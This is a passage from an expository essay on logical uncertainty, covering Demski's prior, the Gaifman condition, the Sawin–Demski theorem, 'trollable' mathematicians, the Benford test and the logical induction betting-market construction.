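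The maximum-entropy prior does not have this problem. If all labellings have equal weight and exactly 90% of the numbers are known to satisfy Q, each number has probability 0.9 of satisfying it. This prior therefore gives the correct probability for a single case when the proportion is known, even though it can't be used to learn a general law from its cases.

#### Is it proper pattern-finding?

Manfred thought a robot that favours simple rules should treat simple numbers differently. Suppose Q is true of the primes and nothing else. Q then holds for the trillionth prime, which has a short description, and a robot that gives weight to simple rules such as "is prime" will expect this. In his most extreme case, Q is true of only one number, and the robot knows that this number can be described in under 100 bits. There are fewer than 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) such descriptions, so the robot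 can rule out nearly all of the 10^100 numbers in the range and is right to prefer those with short descriptions.

Another participant argued that Hahn had looked at only a small part of the prior. One simple way for 90% of numbers to satisfy Q is for Q to mean "not divisible by 10". A theory like that should get far more probability than all the theories that settle 10^99 simple cases by coin tosses.

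Both replies work if Q has a short rule, but the workshop participants were worried about a Q with no pattern that the robot can find. One asked what happens after the robot sees a very long random sequence in which 90% of the cases are true. The defender of Demski's prior answered that the prior would come to favour partial theories, which don't settle individual cases but make each one likely to be true. He conceded that the probabilities of simpler cases might still end up closer to 50%.

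This seems a real defect, because the digits of π are such a case. Let Q(n) be "the nth digit of π isn't 7", and suppose the robot has learnt that Q(n) holds for about 90% of digits. If it can't compute the 10^100th digit, it should still give Q(10^100) probability 0.9. The very short description of 10^100 is no reason to move that probability towards one half.

#### Attempts to fix it

Hahn lists three ideas from the workshop, none of them finished:

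- Christiano suggested choosing the coherent probabilities that maximise a quantity like entropy, with more weight on short sentences.
- The robot could learn that Q is 90% likely to be true of a number chosen at random with short descriptions favoured. Hahn finds this the most promising, but the language would need a way to talk about the weights of its own sentences.
- The process could draw sentences in groups. If 90% of a long list of statements are true, a shorter list can carry the same information, so a process that favours short descriptions of whole groups might get the proportion right by itself.

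*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* gives a later version that resembles the third idea. It feeds random bits to a computer that prints sentences, possibly forever, instead of drawing single sentences. If the whole output is consistent with the sentences already kept, all of it is kept too. A short program can print infinitely many sentences that follow a pattern, so all of them can be added in one step.

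*A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that this version doesn't predict observations as well as Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that gives weight to every program that could have produced the data, with more weight on shorter programs. The argument is only a sketch, and the paper acknowledges a gap in it.

### Becoming certain of a general law

Four computer scientists, Marcus Hutter, John Lloyd, Kee Siong Ng and William Uther, worked out exactly what a prior needs if confirmed cases are to take P(U) to 1. Their *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* builds on Gaifman's rule for statements about every number, now known as the Gaifman condition. Since U implies all its cases, Bayes' theorem gives

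P(U | Q(1) and … and Q(n)) = P(U) / P(Q(1) and … and Q(n)).

If the Gaifman condition holds, the denominator tends to P(U), so the fraction tends to 1 as long as P(U) is above 0. If either condition fails, the fraction doesn't tend to 1. The maximum-entropy prior satisfies the Gaifman condition but has P(U) = 0. Demski's prior has P(U) above 0, but the rivals to U keep the denominator too large to tend to P(U).

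The Gaifman condition conflicts with another natural requirement, that every satisfiable sentence (one true in at least one model) have a positive probability. Hutter and his colleagues name this second requirement after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, won't happen. The sentence about "reachable" numbers is satisfiable, so the second requirement gives it a positive probability. But the sentence implies that Q holds of 0, 1, 2 and every other number we can name, yet fails somewhere. The Gaifman condition gives that combination probability 0, because it allows no exception without a name.

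Hutter and his colleagues keep the Gaifman condition and weaken the other demand. They require positive probability only for sentences that are true in some separating model, which is, roughly, a model where every false general claim has a counterexample with a name. They prove that a prior can meet both conditions, and that the two together are necessary and sufficient for confirming every general law that has such a model.

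We can build one such prior by listing all the sentences that have a separating model and choosing one such model for each. The first model gets weight 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the models in which it is true. Every sentence on the list gets some probability from its own model, and sentences nearer the top get more from theirs, so ordering the list by length again favours short sentences.

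The method uses entropy again when the robot has further knowledge, for example that S has probability 0.7. The robot then chooses the probabilities that fit this knowledge and differ least from the prior, as measured by relative entropy. This is the weighted entropy formula with its sign reversed and the prior weight of each model as w. If the prior gave S probability 0.2, the robot multiplies the weight of every model where S is true by 3.5 and every other weight by 0.375, so proportions within each group stay the same. This is still maximum entropy, and the only change is that simplicity weights replace the equal weights, which prevented learning.

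### What no program can do

The construction requires choosing models for infinitely many sentences, which no program can do in general. Will Sawin and Demski proved at a workshop in July 2013 that the problem extends beyond this construction, and MIRI released a report containing the proof in December 2014.

Their theorem is about two kinds of statement. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 passes a test that a computer can carry out, which makes it a Π₁ statement. The twin prime conjecture is that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes. This is a Π₂ statement, which has the form "for every x there is a y". No single case can refute it, because a search that hasn't found a pair may not have gone far enough.

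Suppose a program revises the robot's credences daily, and the robot's credence in every true Π₁ statement tends to 1. Sawin and Demski proved that, if the credences also meet some plausible coherence requirements, then for any positive threshold, however small, the robot's credence in some short, true Π₂ statements must converge to a value below that threshold.

This can happen with a statement about the robot's own credences. Let S be "after every day there is a later day on which the robot's credence in S is below 1%". Arithmetic can express S using Gödel's method for making sentences refer to themselves.

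1. Suppose S is false. Then from some day N onward, the robot's credence in S never falls below 1%.
2. "From day N onward, the credence in S is at least 1%" is then a true Π₁ statement, because anyone can check each day by running the program. The robot's credence in it tends to 1.
3. That statement contradicts S, so coherence in the limit takes the credence in S to 0. This contradicts step 1.
4. So S is true, and the credence in S falls below 1% again and again. If it settles anywhere, it settles at 1% or less.

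The S in this example is contrived, and nothing here suggests that the twin prime conjecture is affected in the same way. But the theorem shows that a prior that becomes certain of every true law like Goldbach's conjecture must either disbelieve some true statements or be impossible for any program to approximate. Demski's prior avoids both problems because it never becomes fully certain of some laws. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which presents a method based on betting markets, cites the theorem as the reason why the proposal by Hutter and his colleagues has no computable approximation.

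Garrabrant and colleagues also credit Demski's 2012 paper with first formally stating the stronger requirement that any consistent theory whose axioms a computer can list should have a positive probability as a whole. Giving each axiom a positive probability isn't enough for a theory with infinitely many axioms, such as Peano arithmetic, because infinitely many factors below 1 can multiply to 0.

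### Someone else chooses the theorems

True information can badly mislead even a robot whose prior favours simple statements. Demski shows in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that someone who decides which theorems the robot sees can push its credence in an open statement up and down at will.

The simplest version, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, applies to any computable prior that gives every theorem a positive probability and obeys the laws for "and", "or" and "not". Let A be a statement with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

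1. Some theorem B has P(B | A) of at most 1/2. Otherwise every theorem would have a value above 1/2 and every refutable statement a value below it. A program could then separate the provable statements from the refutable ones by computing these values, which is known to be impossible.
2. Since B is a theorem, "A implies B" is one too. The troll shows the robot a proof of "A implies B".
3. This rules out "A and not B" and nothing else. The odds on A were P(A) / P(not A), and they are now P(A) × P(B | A) / P(not A), which is at most half as much.

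Ten such theorems lower A's probability from 1/2 to at most 1/1,025. Theorems of the form "not A implies B", with new choices of B, raise it again, and the troll can alternate between the two kinds forever. Demski compares the lowering of A's probability to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox, the theorem that one can cut a solid ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The proof uses the axiom of choice, and someone who finds the result absurd may come to doubt the axiom.

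The maximum-entropy prior had the same weakness when a mathematician collected sufficient conditions for A or consequences of it. A preference for short sentences doesn't fix it. Having the robot update on "B has a proof" instead of on B doesn't fix it either, although this leaves the troll fewer statements to manipulate.

The troll can make the robot waver over statements that nobody will ever settle, and the same trick works on statements that someone later proves or refutes. The robot can therefore be as wrong as the troll likes just before the answer arrives. Demski worries more about robots that mislead themselves by an unlucky choice of which proofs to look for next. One commenter suggested that the robot might keep its credence in A within a certain range by finding a consequence of "not A" after each consequence of A.

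Someone at MIRI pointed out that the robot ignores where its information comes from. If a person shows you balls from a pit, what you should conclude about the colours in the pit depends on whether they picked the balls at random. The troll's theorems are all true, but the troll selected them, and the robot doesn't take that into account.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that resists the troll by including the order of the theorems. It uses Demski's process with two changes. First, the process rejects only contradictions that a truth table can reveal, so a computer can calculate the probabilities to any accuracy. Second, the robot assumes that the nth theorem it sees is the nth sentence the process drew. It therefore updates on "B was the fifth sentence", which gives it more information than "B is true".

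Suppose the process draws A with probability 1/1,000 and "not A" with the same probability. As long as neither contradicts what the robot has seen, either could be drawn next, so the probability of A must stay between 0.001 and 0.999, whatever the troll has shown so far.

The robot's credence in A also converges. We can choose a finite set of sentences so likely to be drawn that all the sentences outside it have a total probability of 1/100,000. The process then has less than a 1% chance of drawing an outside sentence before it draws A. Once the robot has seen every connection within the set that it will ever see, later theorems can hardly change its credence in A. The final credence depends on which theorems the robot eventually sees, but not on their order.

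A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a hand-drawn explanation of the result, noted that the bounds rule out little. The probabilities of drawing the various sentences add up to 1, so at most 1,000 sentences can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more. For every other sentence, the troll may still be able to move the robot's credence below 0.001. If A and "not A" each have probability 2^−50, the bounds guarantee only that the robot's credence in A stays between about 10^−15 and 1 − 10^−15.

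Another commenter called the method "a bit cheaty", because the robot never learns anything about the troll. After the troll has chosen a thousand theorems to discredit A, the robot still expects the next one to come from the original random draw.

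## How can a method be shown to do better than one half?

Suppose a robot follows the one-half rule and never stops searching for proofs. It eventually gives every provable statement probability 1 and every refutable one probability 0. No method can end up with better probabilities for these statements, so we can't fault the rule if we judge it only by its final probabilities for them. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an even cruder robot, which gives every statement probability 0 until it finds a proof, would also pass this test.

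We could also require the final credences to obey the laws of probability. The one-half rule fails this requirement, but only on statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute. If A, "A and B" and "A and not B" are all such statements, each stays at 1/2 forever, although the probabilities of the last two should add up to that of the first. The axioms do settle questions about particular digits or primes, and for those the requirement allows any credence before the answer is known. The robot could give probability 1 to both "this program prints 0" and "this program prints 1" until the program stops.

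A robot with ten seconds cares about its credence at the deadline. A single statement is a poor test, because if the digit turns out to be 7, a robot that said 1/2 scores better than one that said 1/10. A list of statements is a better test, but the result depends on who chose the list and where it stops. A third test uses an endless sequence of ever harder statements, each with a deadline long before a proof could be found. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, argue that if a question belongs to a class of questions that have been true 25% of the time, a quick answer should be close to 0.25. On a sequence of such questions, the one-half rule assigns 1/2 at every step, so its probabilities never approach 0.25.

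### The Benford test

A sequence of this kind comes from Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*. It uses a notation for very large numbers in which each extra arrow stands for repeating the previous operation:

- 3↑3 is 3^3, or 27.
- 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers of 3 with 7,625,597,484,987 levels.

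The nth statement is "the number with n arrows starts with the digit 1". The first two statements are false. Probably nobody will ever find out whether the third is true.

All these numbers are powers of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 follow Benford's law. The fraction of powers of 3 that start with the digit d approaches log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. This is because 3^k starts with 1 whenever the fractional part of k × log₁₀ 3 is below log₁₀ 2, and these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1. Of the first 100 powers of 3, 28 start with 1. A robot passes the Benford test if its credence in the nth statement approaches log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, as n grows.

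If 30.1% of the statements are true, the average scores are:

| Credence in every statement | Average squared error | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| 0.301 | 0.210 | 0.88 bits |

The difference is modest, and luck could reverse it on a short list. But the test requires the credence to converge to 0.301, so a robot that always assigns probability 1/2 fails regardless of luck.

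The target of 0.301 depends on an assumption that nobody has proved. It is that first digits still follow Benford's law in this sequence, which contains only a tiny selection of the powers of 3, and that there is no quick way to tell which of its numbers start with 1. A similar assumption about last digits would be false. The last digits of the powers of 3 repeat the cycle 3, 9, 7, 1, so a quarter of them end in 7. But every number in the Benford sequence ends in 7, because its exponent always leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. A robot that gave "it ends in 7" a credence of 1/4 would be badly wrong every time. No similar shortcut is known for the first digits, so the assumption is reasonable. Even if it failed for this sequence, another fast-growing sequence that follows Benford's law would work just as well.

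### A program that passes

A programmer could make a robot pass by telling it to answer 0.301 to every statement of this form, but then the programmer would have found the probability, not the robot. The 2015 paper therefore also sets a general test, in which the robot must find the right probability for every sequence that looks like the tosses of a biased coin to anyone with limited time.

To make "looks like" exact, take any program that quickly picks out some of the statements in the sequence, and let K be its length in bits. Among the first m statements that it picks out, the share of truths must differ from p by less than

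c × K × √(log log m) / √m,

where c is a constant for the whole sequence. The √m is there because the sampling error of real coin tosses shrinks at about that rate. Longer programs get more leeway because there are so many of them that some will pick out unusual selections by luck. If coin tosses with probability p decided which statements were true, the sequence would meet this condition with probability 1.

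The program that passes the general test treats prediction as a search for the right class of similar statements. Gowers's account of credences in mathematics depended on such a class too, but left the choice to judgement. For statement number N, the program does the following:

1. It tries each of the credences 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1.
2. It lists the short programs that accept statement N. Each of them defines a class to which the statement belongs.
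3. For two such classes X and Y, it goes through the earlier statements that belong to both, in order, and stops at the first one that it can't settle in the time allowed. It then has Q settled statements, of which a share F are true.
4. It gives the credence P a penalty equal to the larger of K(X) and |F − P| × √Q / (K(Y) × √(log log Q)), where K(X) and K(Y) are the lengths of the two programs.
5. For each Y, it finds the X with the smallest penalty. It then answers with the P whose worst penalty over all Y is smallest.

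X is a proposed class of similar statements, and Y is a possible reason to treat statement N as a special case. The K(X) part of the penalty counts against contrived classes. The other part grows when the share of true statements stays far from P over many cases.

For example, suppose a 20-bit program defines a class in which 30.1% of the settled statements are true, and use it as both X and Y. With a million settled statements, the second part of the penalty for P = 0.5 is only about 6, so the penalty is 20 for both 0.5 and 0.301, and this comparison doesn't distinguish them. With 100 million settled statements, the penalty for 0.5 rises to about 58, while the penalty for 0.301 stays at 20.

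The proof that the program passes uses the same idea. If P is close to the true frequency p, using the whole sequence as X keeps the penalty below a fixed limit, whatever Y is. If P is wrong by some fixed amount, the whole sequence can be used as Y. Only finitely many programs X are short enough to stay below the limit, and the factor √Q eventually pushes the penalty above it for each of those, so a wrong P eventually has a higher penalty than one close to p.

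The running time is roughly N⁴ times the time allowed for settling one statement, which is a factor of 10^24 for the millionth statement. If the program considered only the Benford sequence, a real computer would settle two statements and get stuck on the third. Garrabrant and colleagues agree that the running time is impractical, and they say they did not try to satisfy the laws of probability in the limit.

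### A simpler idea that probably fails

Before finding this program, Garrabrant tried an approach based on Solomonoff induction, described in a post in the series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. The robot draws programs at random, with short ones more likely, until it finds one that quickly gives the right answer to every question settled so far. Its credence in the next statement is the chance that a program found this way answers "true".

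This seemed promising, because a program that randomly answers "true" to 30.1% of the Benford statements is more likely to get a long run of them right than one that uses any other percentage. But a program survives only if all its answers are right, and that can distort its answers to single questions. Let A be an early statement in the Benford sequence, Z a much later one, and T the statement "A and Z are both true or both false".

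1. The robot must answer T before it has time to work out A or Z. The sensible credence is 0.301² + 0.699², or about 0.579.
2. When Z comes up, the robot has had time to work out A. Suppose A is true.
3. A program that said T was true must now say that Z is true, or one of its two answers is certain to be wrong. A program that said T was false must say that Z is false.
4. About 57.9% of the programs therefore say that Z is true, although A tells us nothing about Z.

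If A is false, the same reasoning gives Z a credence of 42.1%. Neither figure is close to 30.1%. If 30.1% of the early statements are true, the average squared error on the late ones is about 0.244, barely better than the 0.25 the robot would get by always answering 1/2. When the robot learns A, it should revise its credence in T and keep its credence in Z unchanged, but it has already answered T.

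A commenter found gaps in the argument. For instance, the programs might keep the right credence for Z by answering T differently from the start. The reply was that this would be just as bad, since statements like T also look like tosses of a biased coin and should get a credence of 0.579. Nobody in the discussion had a full proof that the approach fails, but the example gives good reason to expect that it does.

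### Credences as prices in a market

In a betting market, someone who bets only on Benford statements wins or loses money only on those statements. *Logical Induction* bases its method on this.

Each day, the robot announces a price between 0 and 1 dollar for every statement, and must buy and sell tickets at that price. A slow proof search adds new theorems over time. The traders are computer programs. On day n, a trader must compute its orders from the prices so far in time polynomial in n, meaning at most some fixed power of n.

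We value a trader's tickets and cash under every truth assignment that the theorems found so far allow. A trader exploits the robot if, across all days and allowed assignments, this value never falls below some fixed sum, such as −$100, but has no upper limit. A robot is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

This criterion replaces the old requirement that no set of bets should lose for certain, which only a logically omniscient bettor could meet. Hacking had weakened that requirement by counting only the cases the bettor hasn't ruled out. Garrabrant and colleagues also limit the bookmaker's computing time, so a trader who would need a trillion years to find a winning bet doesn't count against the robot.

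For example, suppose the robot prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked about $5 and then gains 50 cents a day without limit. The one-half rule prevents this by raising the price to $1 when the proof arrives.

But a trader can exploit the rule by repeating the bookmaker's bet on A, "A and B" and "A and not B" every day, using two new far-off digits of π each time. The trader gains 50 cents a day and risks nothing.

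The maximum-entropy prior assigns probability 1/4 to each of the two compounds, so this trader makes no profit from it. A trader needs some information about the digits to exploit that prior.

### The trader who sells sevens

Suppose the robot treats every statement "the nth digit of π is 7" as a basic statement and prices it at 0.50. A trader sells one ticket on each. It gains 50 cents if the digit isn't 7 and loses 50 cents if it is. If one digit in ten is a 7, the average gain per ticket is

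0.9 × 0.50 − 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.40.

Of the first 1,000 decimals of π, 95 are sevens, so trading on all 1,000 would have gained the trader 905 × $0.50 − 95 × $0.50, or $405. This requires only a rough estimate of how often sevens occur, not the digits themselves.

If the robot lowers its price to 0.30, the trader still gains 20 cents a ticket on average, and at 0.11 it gains one cent. A trader that sells whenever the price is above 0.11 therefore exploits the robot if this happens infinitely often, because its gains have no limit. So a logical inductor's price can be above 0.11 only finitely often. The same is true of 0.101 or any other price above 0.10. If the price is below 0.10, a trader makes money by buying tickets instead. The price must therefore approach 0.10 to stop both kinds of trader.

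This sketch leaves out three complications, the first of which is risk. If the trader sells a ticket every day but the digits take longer and longer to settle, its unsettled tickets pile up. The theorems proved so far don't rule out that all those digits are sevens, so the trader's possible loss grows without limit, which by definition means it isn't exploiting the robot. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore have the trader hold at most one unsettled ticket in total. It then sells less often but still sells infinitely many tickets.

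The trader's orders must also change continuously with the price, so it sells fewer tickets as the price falls towards 0.11 instead of stopping suddenly there. This rule is needed because the robot's prices and the trader's orders depend on each other. For example, a trader might buy a ticket on the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents" when the price is below 50 cents, and otherwise sell one. This trader would buy or sell at every price. If its orders changed gradually from buying to selling, there would be some price in between at which it did neither.

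The ordinary digits of π are too easy to compute. A program can find the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so another trader could work out each digit and bet on it, which would push the price towards 0 or 1 instead of 0.10. Garrabrant and colleagues use much later digits, at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. On the usual definition, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is far too long to write out. The same calculation applies to these digits, provided that a tenth of them are sevens.

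### Sequences that look random

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general theorem about such sequences. It has three conditions:

- A program can write down the nth statement in time polynomial in n.
- The axioms prove or refute every statement in the sequence.
- The share of truths tends to p in the whole sequence, and also in every endless part of it that an efficient trader could pick out by looking at the prices so far.

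The robot's price for the nth statement on day n then tends to p.

Only the third condition is hard to check. No one has shown that it holds for the Ackermann digits of π, so the theorem gives 0.10 only if we assume those digits have no pattern a trader could use. If they have one, 0.10 is wrong, and a trader who knows the pattern can make money from a robot that keeps answering 0.10.

The same argument keeps the price at 1/2 for some statements. Let the nth statement be "the nth Ackermann digit of π is even". If half of these digits are even, a trader that buys or sells tickets at 0.50 gains 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.50 = 0 on average. At a price of 0.55, a seller would gain an average of five cents a ticket. The logical inductor's price therefore tends to 1/2. The one-half rule also gives 1/2, but it would do so whatever the share of even digits was.

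An answer of 1/2 can be right even when the results look bad. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine statements that come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in a group are all true if a certain late digit of π is even, and all false if it's odd. The latest complete group contains about 90% of the statements so far, so each time a group ends, either about 90% or more of the statements so far have been true, or about 10% or fewer. A robot that answered 1/2 every time would look badly calibrated, even though it had no way to predict the next digit. A stronger version of the theorem covers this case by checking only selections of statements spaced far enough apart that each answer arrives before the next bet.

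### Learning from examples before the proof arrives

The maximum-entropy prior couldn't learn from examples, but a logical inductor can, again because of a simple trader. Suppose a slow program prints 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but the axioms can't prove this in general. For each input, running the program gives a proof. The one-half rule prices "on input n, it prints 0, 1 or 2" at 50 cents until the run finishes. A trader can buy a ticket, wait for the run to finish, collect a dollar and buy the next one, gaining 50 cents each time. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its day-n price for the statement about input n tends to $1 as n grows, even if that run takes far longer than n days.

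Even if the inductor cannot predict which of the three numbers the program will print, its prices for "it prints 0", "it prints 1" and "it prints 2" must add up to nearly $1. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying all three tickets when their total price is too low, or selling all three when it is too high.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced results without proofs. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he could reasonably trust the next one before checking it.

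A logical inductor's price for each statement also converges. If the price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. Someone who chooses which theorems the robot sees can still mislead it for a long time. But if a program determines the order of the theorems, they can't make the robot's credence in a statement swing forever between fixed values.

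### Finding the prices

It isn't obvious that any robot could set prices that no efficient trader exploits, since there are infinitely many traders. The proof gives an explicit procedure:

1. List all the efficient traders.
2. Make a copy of each trader for each budget of 1, 2, 3 or more dollars, and scale down the copy's orders so that it can never lose more than its budget.
3. Combine all the copies into one big trader. The copy of trader number k with a budget of b dollars has its orders multiplied by 1/2^(k+b).
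4. On day n, search for prices at which the combined trader's orders can gain at most 1/2^n dollars under any truth assignment.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the search in step 4 succeeds, but it requires continuous functions, which is why the orders had to be continuous. The combined trader can gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1 in total. No single trader can exploit the robot, because one of its copies could then do so too, and the combined trader would gain without limit.

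The procedure itself doesn't use the meaning of any statement. Its input from the proof search might be only that statement 92,305 or statement 19,666 is true and that statement 8,517 is false. The maximum-entropy prior starts with the same kind of information, but it is calculated by counting rows, without using how the statements are written. In the market, some traders are programs that can write out "the nth Ackermann digit of π is 7" for every n, and their bets move the prices to reflect the pattern.

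The robot can use a single procedure to obey the laws of probability in the limit and still give the right frequencies to statements that it can't yet settle. Demski's 2012 prior had already achieved the first, and the program that passes the Benford test achieved only the second. This is a strong theoretical result against the idea that a reasoner without a proof can't do better than 1/2, but it only covers what happens eventually.

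### How long is eventually?

The theorems don't give a day by which the price gets close to the right value, and no program could compute one in general for provable statements. Suppose a program could compute, for any statement S and any margin, a day after which the price of S stays within that margin of $1 if S is provable. We could then find out whether S is provable by searching for a proof while watching the price. The search would find a proof if there is one. Otherwise the price would settle below $1, so for some margin we would see it too low after the computed day. But no program can decide which statements are provable.

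The procedure is also too slow to use. To find its prices, it tries one list of fractions after another and checks each against every relevant truth assignment. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and compare logical induction to Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run either but has inspired practical methods.

A more basic limitation is that the criterion allows bad prices on any finite number of days. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on day 23, it is still a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit from one bad day. By the same theorem, a robot could price every statement at 1/2 for the first trillion days, then switch to good prices, and still meet the criterion. So meeting the criterion doesn't show whether a robot's answer about the trillionth prime, after ten seconds, is any good. To judge that, we still need scores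 on actual questions, which are difficult to choose.

### Very rare events

The theorems guarantee only that the difference between a price and the right value tends to 0. That's a weak guarantee for very small probabilities. If the right value is one in a billion, a price of 0.001 is within 0.001 of it but a million times too high. With a fixed frequency, the relative error also becomes small, because the difference eventually falls far below a billionth, but it may never become small if the right values themselves shrink towards 0.

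Based on the density of primes, the probability that the Fermat number F_n is prime is about 1.7 × 10^−10 for n = 33, and it halves each time n increases by one. A robot that instead used a probability of 1/n² would give F_33 a probability of 1/1,089, more than five million times too high. It would expect about 0.03 Fermat primes from F_33 onward, while the density estimate gives 3.4 × 10^−10.

Both sets of probabilities tend to 0, so the guarantee doesn't distinguish them. A trader who sells these tickets can't exploit the difference either. Suppose it starts with $100 at F_33, sells as many tickets as it can cover, waits for the result, and then does the same with F_34 and every later number in turn. If none of the numbers is prime, the trader wins every bet, and each sale multiplies its money by 1/(1 − 1/n²). The product of all these factors is 33/32, so the trader never has more than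 $103.13.

The logarithmic loss hardly penalises the robot either. If all these Fermat numbers are composite, its total loss over the infinite sequence is log₂(33/32), or about 0.04 bits, while a robot that assigns probability 1/2 loses one bit on every number. Both measures therefore expose an answer of one half but barely separate one in a thousand from one in a billion. That difference matters a great deal to someone deciding how much to pay for protection against a rare event.
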